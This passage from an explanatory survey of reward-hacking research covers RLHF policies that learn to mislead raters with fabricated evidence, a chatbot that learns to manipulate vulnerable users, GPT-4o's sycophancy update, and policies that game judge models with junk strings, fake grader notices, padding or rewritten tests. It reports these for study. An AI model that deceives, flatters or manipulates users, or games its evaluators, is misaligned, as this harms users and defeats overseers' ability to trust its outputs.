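None of these tests shows whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using 150 hours of work by human raters. They presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025.

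Wen and colleagues took their reading task from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They trained it in two separate runs, one using a preference model fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other using a general preference model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.

The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. There were too few human ratings of programs to fit a preference model, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot had checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

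They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without revealing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The gold labels came from people who had worked without a time limit.

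| | Reading, task-specific preference model | Reading, general preference model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. In the first column, the raters ended up doing worse than random guessing. The false-positive rates cover only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so they measure how convincing its wrong answers to the same questions were at each point. The raters did make an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before.

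The raters' comments help explain why they accepted wrong answers. Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and the fabricated evidence was more believable. One argument about academic publishing included invented statistics, and the rater who accepted it cited them as a reason.

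The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program written after training passed only 27% of the full test suite, down from 58% for the earlier one, but unlike the earlier program it passed every test the student tried. When Wen and colleagues trained on the gold labels instead, correctness improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people much less often.

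Researchers who later examined the released code found serious problems with the reading experiment. The code cut every story down to its first 482 tokens. About 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o's comparison with the full versions, so the policy usually had no way to find the right answer. The preference models were not given any of the story, so they had no way to recognize the right answer and could reward little besides how convincing an argument sounded.

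The same researchers then reran the version with the general preference model. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. For the corrected run, they gave the whole story to both the policy and the preference model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 (which can read much longer texts), and had the policy reason before it answered. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, from about 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts may explain why the original effect disappeared.

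This re-examination corrected only one of the three experiments and involved no human raters. The researchers didn't rerun the programming experiment, although they found that its code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

The original team replied that the flawed reward was intentional. They argued that real raters can't check a long text in a few minutes and that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. They added that they had never prompted the policy to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Both sides accept that training can reward misleading people, but they disagree about whether this experiment resembled ordinary training closely enough to show that it happens there.

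The criticism doesn't undermine the human ratings. People did accept more wrong answers from the policies after training, and nobody has shown otherwise. But the reading results no longer support the claim that a standard training setup produces such policies. In the corrected run, where the policy could find the right answer and the preference model could check it, the policy learned to answer correctly. The results support only a narrower conclusion, that training can make a policy more persuasive without making it more accurate when the policy can't find correct answers and its evaluator can't check them. The programming result is better supported, though someone should rerun the experiment with complete problem descriptions.

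### Approval from users

A policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn what wins approval from annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. If developers train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the policy can learn what wins approval from each kind of user.

Williams and colleagues, whose booking chatbot learned to lie about failed reservations, studied this in three other settings. In the first, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist; in the second, they asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking; and in the third, they raised political questions. The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training, and another language model played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot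 toward the highly rated replies and away from the poorly rated ones. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When users asked about a harmful choice, for instance, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, since users who went ahead had a good time at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy conversations, because many real people would give a higher rating to a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the users sensible and left only a few who would reward the chatbot for encouraging, say, drug use. Each conversation began with background on the user, which hinted that the person was either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent-minded. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to pick them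 out and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even in a variation where the background didn't mention gullibility.

A small minority is enough because a policy can give different answers to different inputs. The 98% would give harmful encouragement lower ratings, so the policy gets the most reward by giving them good advice and giving harmful encouragement only to the minority. Good advice to the majority doesn't lower the minority's ratings.

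This also makes the behavior hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran their chatbots through standard tests, including the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on manipulable users. When only 2% of users were manipulable, the scores were the same as before training. The tests don't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

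They tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up three quarters of the training data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior fell only slightly. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter the conversations before training. It removed those it judged harmful, however highly the user had rated them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. The booking chatbot stopped lying about reservations but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had more trouble detecting this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly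 harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

These results all come from simulated users, whose weaknesses Williams and colleagues chose. It is still unclear how many real users would reward such replies. But the exact number matters less given the targeting result, because a very small share of manipulable users could be enough for a model to learn to manipulate them.

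OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

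The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably made things worse because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to excessive focus on short-term feedback.

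This account fits the mechanism well, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery went away. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a related effect in 14 models. Putting a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without further training.

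OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a similar reason. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none that it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had gone into the reward. If users rated flattering answers higher during training, they would have done so in the trial too.

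A few expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results from users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to block a release over behavioral problems even when users' ratings are good.

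## How does a policy find the weak points of a judge model?

Unlike a human rater, a frozen judge model makes the same mistakes throughout training, so a policy that trains against it for long enough may run into them. This can happen even if the policy does no planning and has no information that a judge exists.

A policy first finds a judge's weak points by chance. It gives many different answers to the same prompt, and a few of them are strange. One might break off after an opening brace, and another might only state that it is correct. If the judge accepts such an answer, training makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat the pattern. The judge then has more opportunities to accept it, and each acceptance raises the probability again. This growth can be slow for a long time and then very fast.

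The pictures answer from Wang's run could have been an early step in such a process, if its 0.82 beat the group's average.

### Training too long against a preference model

Developers had often seen training against a preference model go wrong in this way, but human judgments cost too much for anyone to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter preference model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller "proxy" preference models on those labels. They then trained a policy against one of the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

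The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too at first, then peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started as. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the preference model. The slope reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and any training beyond that point makes the answers worse while the score on the developer's screen goes on improving. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. It also happened without any training, when they drew $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. For that method they chose a formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with $n$ as high as 60,000.

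Selection explains part of the effect. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus random error, picking the highest-scoring answers also favors answers with errors that happen to raise their scores. But Gao and colleagues show that with simple, well-behaved errors, this would only slow the improvement, and the gold reward would still rise whenever the proxy's score did. Since the gold reward fell, either the errors were less well behaved or something besides selection contributed.

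Larger preference models and more data both gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the models hardly beat guessing. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point only stopped it earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How far a developer can safely push depends on the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have worked out how. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

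$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4. Letting the policy drift much further than $\log M$ risks overoptimization and adds no gain. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a preference model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 judgments. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's choices, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality.

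These results describe averages, so a developer can use the curves to estimate roughly when quality will start to decline, but not to predict which flaw the policy will end up repeating.

### Exposure

A policy does not always settle on whatever the judge accepts most readily. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small judge to grade mathematics, which made it more accurate, and then used it to train a policy. After about 450 iterations the reward surged, while the score that GPT-4o later gave the same answers dropped steeply. The policy had begun to submit a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish.

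The judge had similar faults before fine-tuning. In tests it accepted empty symbols 24% of the time and gibberish 21% of the time, compared with 11% for gibberish after fine-tuning. Yet Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation when they trained a policy against the original judge. They suspected that their policies weren't strong enough to find the faults.

Lyu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that a pattern can grow only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates and call the result *exposure*. Suppose a training step contains 256 answers. A pattern that the policy produces 1.2% of the time appears about three times, and if the judge accepts it 63% of the time, it earns

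$$256 \times 0.012 \times 0.63 \approx 1.9$$

rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the policy produces only once in a thousand answers, earns about 0.23. The judge's worst fault may therefore matter much less than a milder one that the policy keeps stumbling on.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems against seven judges in turn. They tracked 14 patterns that earlier work had shown to fool judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", random characters, a fake system notice ordering the grader to approve, and a claim that the answer is correct because of "advanced algorithms". Before training, they tried each pattern on 471 problems to measure how often each judge accepted it. They also sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems to see how often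 the pattern appeared. During training, the judge supplied the only reward, while a hidden answer checker recorded whether the answers were correct.

There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 24 paired four judges with hard and easy problems, nine tried the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that type, accepted by the judge, had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the first exploited pattern in six of those runs. In five runs, the first exploited pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often.

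Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten more runs before starting them. In six, they chose two patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors would give different predictions. In the other four, they added a rule that automatically rejected one pattern, as a developer might after noticing a fault.

| Prediction based on | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with two chosen patterns (6) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) |
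|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The false-positive rate is still a useful predictor of which patterns a policy will exploit. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 94% of the time, and higher exposure 97% of the time. Exposure improves on the false-positive rate mainly by predicting which of several badly judged patterns the policy will exploit first.

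Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. Exploitation set in at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, so the pattern that earns 1.9 rewards per step should take hold around step 140, though this estimate could be off by a factor of nearly two. This fits the compounding account, in which a pattern must collect a certain number of rewards before it takes hold. The first pattern to take hold in each run had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps.

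### How the patterns got into the policy

The experiment's main weakness is that Lyu and colleagues supplied the patterns themselves. The policy almost never produced them on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers falling into any of the 14 families. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, they would have earned about eight rewards over a whole run, far fewer than the 234 that the fastest successful pattern needed.

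They therefore took 2,000 of the policy's own correct solutions, replaced some with the bare strings, and briefly fine-tuned the policy on the mixture before reinforcement learning began. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, which is 6, 24 or 80 copies. They rotated these proportions across three versions of the policy so that every string appeared at each proportion once. This makes the experiment a good causal test, because a judge's vulnerability to "{" stays the same in all three versions and only the policy's tendency to write "{" changes. None of the three control runs, which used policies fine-tuned without planted strings, led to exploitation, while all three matching runs with planted strings did.

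But planting the patterns also decides much of the result in advance. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were junk, which no developer would knowingly use. The experiment shows which pattern comes to dominate when a policy already produces several of them occasionally. It can't show how often ordinary training leads to that situation, or whether these 14 patterns would be the ones to appear. The six runs with two patterns are closer to real conditions because only 3% to 3.8% of their examples were junk, but they too involve one small policy and short answers to mathematics problems.

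Contamination at around that level does occur by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve about 16,000 arithmetic puzzles in code and kept the solutions that passed the tests, a common way to prepare training data. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always returned "True". When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the puzzles with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on o4-mini's solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated. These models had access to the test file, so they weren't persuading a judge, but a rare habit would enter through the data in the same way.

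Policies have also found a judge's faults without any planting. This happened in Huang and colleagues' run and in the run where Zhao and colleagues saw answers shrink to openers such as "Solution". Huang and colleagues' policy was larger than Lyu and colleagues' and trained for longer, and both differences give a rare string more chances to appear. Nobody measured how often these policies had produced the winning strings beforehand, so it is unknown whether exposure would have predicted them.

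Rarity does seem to protect a judge in other settings. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues (a different Wang from the author of the pictures run) planted faults in the judge instead of the policy. They gave a bonus to answers that used certain words, followed a rigid format, blessed the reader or praised themselves, and tried each bonus on two kinds of task. The policy exploited six of the eight combinations. It never found the bonus for blessings on instruction-following tasks or the one for format on medical questions. They think this is probably because such answers are so rare on those tasks.

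### Why only on hard problems?

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy exploited patterns only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set but not on the easy set. Some patterns on the easy set went unexploited at exposures as high as 9.4, nearly five times the level at which exploitation had appeared on hard problems.

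The explanation lies in the way GRPO turns scores into credit. With eight answers per problem and accept-or-reject verdicts, let $q$ be the share of the eight that the judge accepts. Each accepted answer then receives

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

(The 7 comes from a standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of answers, which makes the credits slightly smaller than those in the earlier four-answer example.)

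Suppose the policy answers a hard problem with seven honest but failed attempts and one "{", and the judge accepts only the brace. Then $q$ is 1/8 and the brace gets a credit of about 2.47. On an easy problem, the judge might accept five honest solutions along with the brace, so $q$ is 6/8 and the credit is about 0.54. The judge makes the same mistake both times, but on the easy problem the mistake reinforces the brace less than a quarter as strongly.

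The judge also rejects the brace some of the time, and those rejections matter more on easy problems. If six honest solutions pass and the judge rejects the brace, the brace loses about 1.62. Averaging over both verdicts, a pattern with false-positive rate $f$ gains credit in proportion to

$$\frac{f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted roughly 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. For a pattern with $f = 0.63$, the formula gives an expected credit of about +1.0 on the hard problems and just below zero on the easy ones. On easy problems, the judge accepts the brace about as often as anything else the policy writes, so the brace gives the policy no advantage there. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expected credit by how often the policy produced each pattern. The product separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones better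 than exposure did, putting 99% of pairs in the right order instead of 97%. Most of the improvement came from the easy problems.

The hard and easy sets differed in source as well as difficulty, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of difficulty. The arithmetic applies whatever the source, though, and doesn't depend entirely on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without that division, an accepted answer would still have received about twice as much credit on hard problems as on easy ones.

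When the judge accepts all eight answers, none gets any credit. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked a request, but used a program that rewarded it only for stating the right decision. The model nearly always did, so it learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps, and its explanations didn't improve.

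Difficulty can also encourage models to cheat after training, when group credit is not involved. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests of five models on games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with loopholes left open. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder.

### Why a judge's accuracy predicts so little

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, which rarely contain the patterns that later cause trouble. A judge that made no mistakes except always accepting the 14 patterns would be about 99.99% accurate on the untrained policy's answers, where the patterns appeared 19 times in 174,760 answers. Training could then move the policy toward the answers that the measurement missed.

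Lyu and colleagues reran the comparison that had puzzled Huang and colleagues, using the same two judges. On the policy's own answers, the fine-tuned judge had an accuracy of 97.9% and the original 93.3%. Policies nevertheless exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original, and because both judges faced the same starting policies, its higher acceptance gave it the higher exposure. High accuracy isn't a warning sign either. The most accurate of the first four judges, at 98.5%, accepted almost none of the strings, and no policy exploited it. (Whether larger judges or ones that reason before deciding do better is a separate matter.)

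You can't tell from a judge's overall error rate, even a correct one, whether its errors have anything in common. Random errors do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results, and with 30% within about two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. If each group has a probability $p$ of reversal, the average credit is $(1 - 2p)$ times the correct credit. At 20%, the credit is 0.6 times its correct size but keeps its sign, so training still pushes the policy in the right direction. The policy can't exploit these errors because nothing it writes makes them more likely.

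A policy can exploit a judge's error that always follows the same feature of the text. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimal numbers and accepted any answer, right or wrong, that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum correctly, so accuracy rose but leveled off too low. When the word was "python", they learned to write code that they couldn't run and invent its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

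In a related test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it covered errors in only one direction. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training turned out worse, apparently because the reward now steadily pushed the model toward errors in that direction.

Whether a pattern tends to accompany good work can also affect how soon it spreads. In their experiments with biased judges, Wang and colleagues compared how often each rewarded habit appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. The habits most closely tied to success took hold earliest, one of them by step 68. Self-praise on instruction-following tasks, which was more common in failed answers, took until step 478. A habit that often appears in good answers shares in the credit those answers earn, even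 before its own bonus makes much difference. (This rests on only six runs. Lyu and colleagues' strings couldn't benefit in the same way, since they contained no solution.)

A judge can be badly wrong about quality and still train a policy well if it ranks answers correctly, because group credit depends on comparisons. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a checker that was missing one of the security rules. It scored the trained model's explanations far too low, but the model improved about as much as one trained on exact scores. But a model trained with a checker that couldn't detect padding learned to cite eight reasons where three had determined the decision, and its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 while the checker gave it 0.94. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, the padding returned each time, though the damage was usually smaller.

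### When one exploit displaces another

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can predict which pattern takes hold first but not which one the policy ends up with. In one run, the policy had learned by step 50 to claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed its answer, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. By step 70 a second pattern had also taken hold, a claim that the answer "can be proven" by unnamed theorems, and by the end of the run it had replaced the first. The starting policy had produced this second pattern so rarely that its exposure was only 0.89, less than half that of any pattern that took hold first in the main runs.

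The formula for expected credit explains the change. At first the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns did better than average, and the commoner one collected more rewards. Once it filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate rose toward its own 61%, and it could gain little more. The judge accepted the rival 90% of the time, so the rival was still well above average:

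$$\frac{0.90 - 0.61}{\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.39}} \approx 0.6$$

In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit took hold, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. Later in training, the false-positive rate is therefore a better guide to which pattern will take hold, as long as the policy still occasionally produces the pattern that the judge accepts more often. In a repeat of the run just described, the policy had stopped making the claim about theorems by the time that claim would have had the advantage, and the first pattern remained dominant. Blocking one pattern can also allow another to take hold. When a rule rejected the dominant pattern from an earlier run, a different one took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

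Takeovers like these may happen only with exploits that fill the whole answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted nothing in the policy or the judge. They had GPT-4o-mini check answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, and had three stronger models review its decisions. Among the criteria for which the policy newly earned credit, the share that all three reviewers judged unmet grew during training, rising from 39% to 65% for medical questions.

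No single trick came to dominate here. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. Each kind of mistake accounted for about a third of the total, and those proportions barely changed during training. A long medical answer can contain all three faults at once, and the policy can get credit for each. Patterns such as answering only "{" have to compete, because an answer can use only one of them.

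## Does a stronger judge stop the exploitation?

GPT-4o-mini, the judge that gave medical answers credit for criteria they didn't meet, is a small, cheap model. The obvious response is to use a better judge, but how long that would help depends on what makes a judge exploitable.

On the *gap account*, a judge's resistance to exploitation depends on how far its ability exceeds the policy's. A judge that works today will then fail once policies catch up with it, and a developer training the strongest existing model has no stronger model to judge it. On the *judge account*, resistance depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whichever policy it is scoring. Developers could then measure a judge, improve it and expect the improvement to last.

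Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", which is the gap account. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, but later declined while its reward kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic. When the researchers weakened the judge further, by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner. But this both lowered the judge's own ability and widened the gap between it and the policy, so either account could explain the result.

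### Crossing policies with judges

To separate the two accounts, Wang paired policies and judges so that the gap and the judge's quality didn't always change together. The experiment used two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion. Wang tested 12 combinations, running each two to four times. One of these runs produced the pictures answer.

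Wang measured a judge's quality before training by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. For each combination, he also set the score that counted as acceptance so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. These are the results for the smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 33%:

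| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

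Better judges limited the exploitation, but none made the policy much more accurate. Across all 12 combinations, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 0.04, although the judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. Even the best judge, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ended up accepting 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger policy's.

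To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang calculated the *depth* of exploitation from the initial false-positive rate $f_0$ and the later rate $f$:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

A depth of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and a depth of 1 means it accepts all of them. For the larger policy and the best judge, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 22% to 54%, a depth of 0.41.

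Two comparisons contradict the gap account. Wang defined the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. By this measure, the gap was larger between the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy (2.40) than between the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy (1.49). The gap account therefore predicts that the smaller policy would take at least as long as the larger one to exploit its judge, and would exploit it no more deeply. Instead, the smaller policy reached a depth of 0.3 after about 17 steps and leveled off at 0.82, while the larger policy took 45 steps to reach 0.3 and leveled off at 0.41. A similar comparison with weaker judges had the same outcome.

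Across all 12 combinations, depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so better judges tended to be exploited less. Depth's correlation with the gap was only −0.30, which could easily be chance. But 12 combinations are too few to establish that AUC predicts depth better than the gap does, and neither measure reliably predicted how soon exploitation began.

Within each family, the larger judge resisted exploitation better. Across families, size didn't predict resistance well. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. AUC isn't a complete measure of a judge's quality either. A Llama judge and a Qwen3 judge had almost the same AUC on the larger policy's answers, but their depths were 0.80 and 0.98.

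AUC probably succeeded here because Wang's policies exploited ordinary mistakes. They got more than a third of problems wrong from the start, so a test on their early answers already included plenty of the mistakes that training would later favor. In other cases, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a poor predictor of whether a policy will exploit it. The strings that Lyu and colleagues planted, for example, were rare, so exposure mattered.

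Wang and an AI assistant read 220 of the accepted answers, and the assistant classified the first error in each. In 127 answers, it was a mistake in setting up the solution, such as a missing step. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, like the line 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 in the pictures answer, and in 28 it was a misread quantity from the problem. Arithmetic slips were about as common among the wrong answers accepted by the 7-billion-parameter judge as among those accepted by the 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

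### How far the experiment reaches

Control runs that rewarded correct answers directly showed that the larger policy had room to improve. The smaller policy gained only about two points in these runs, which is within the margin of error, so it may not have been able to learn much in 150 steps from any reward.

The gold labels were also imperfect, because the automatic parser that extracted final answers sometimes picked the wrong number from a correct solution. In a check of 50 answers from the larger policy that the best judge had accepted but the gold labels marked wrong, 12 were right. Correcting for this lowers the depth for that combination from 0.41 to 0.37, so the judge did slightly better than it first appeared.

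A more serious limitation is that Wang used tiny models on a single kind of problem, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. That judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so it was hardly weaker. Kenton and colleagues' claim is about policies that become more capable than their judges, which Wang's experiment barely tests. The results therefore count against the idea that a judge is safe from exploitation if it is sufficiently stronger than the policy, but they don't show whether exploitation gets worse once the policy matches or surpasses the judge.

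Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, keeping GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The share of new credits that were undeserved rose by about 25 percentage points in all three runs. The larger policies wrote better answers but didn't exploit the judge noticeably more or less. This favors the judge account, though it rests on one run at each size.

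The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as many undeserved credits in total as the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On the original policy's answers, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% on medical questions and 20% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the share of new credits that were undeserved stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

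Making a judge larger can help even when it is already larger than the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that a policy with 4 billion parameters did better with larger judges, up to the largest tested, which had 14 billion. In a fit to 16 combinations, doubling the size of a judge that answered directly added 136 points to the policy's Elo rating, a lead that on the usual scale means winning about 69% of head-to-head comparisons. For judges that reasoned first, the gain was 116 points, though the 8-billion reasoning judge slightly outdid the 14-billion one. The fit uses the top ratings from each run, so it doesn't show how well the policies held up with further training.

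A better judge cannot make up for poor criteria. After Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with the original policy's. They preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they used the list of criteria, but preferred the original on 78% when they judged overall quality without the list. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little rewarded avoiding errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on unreliable graders, also concludes that a better judge doesn't fix badly specified criteria.

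### Judges that reason before they score

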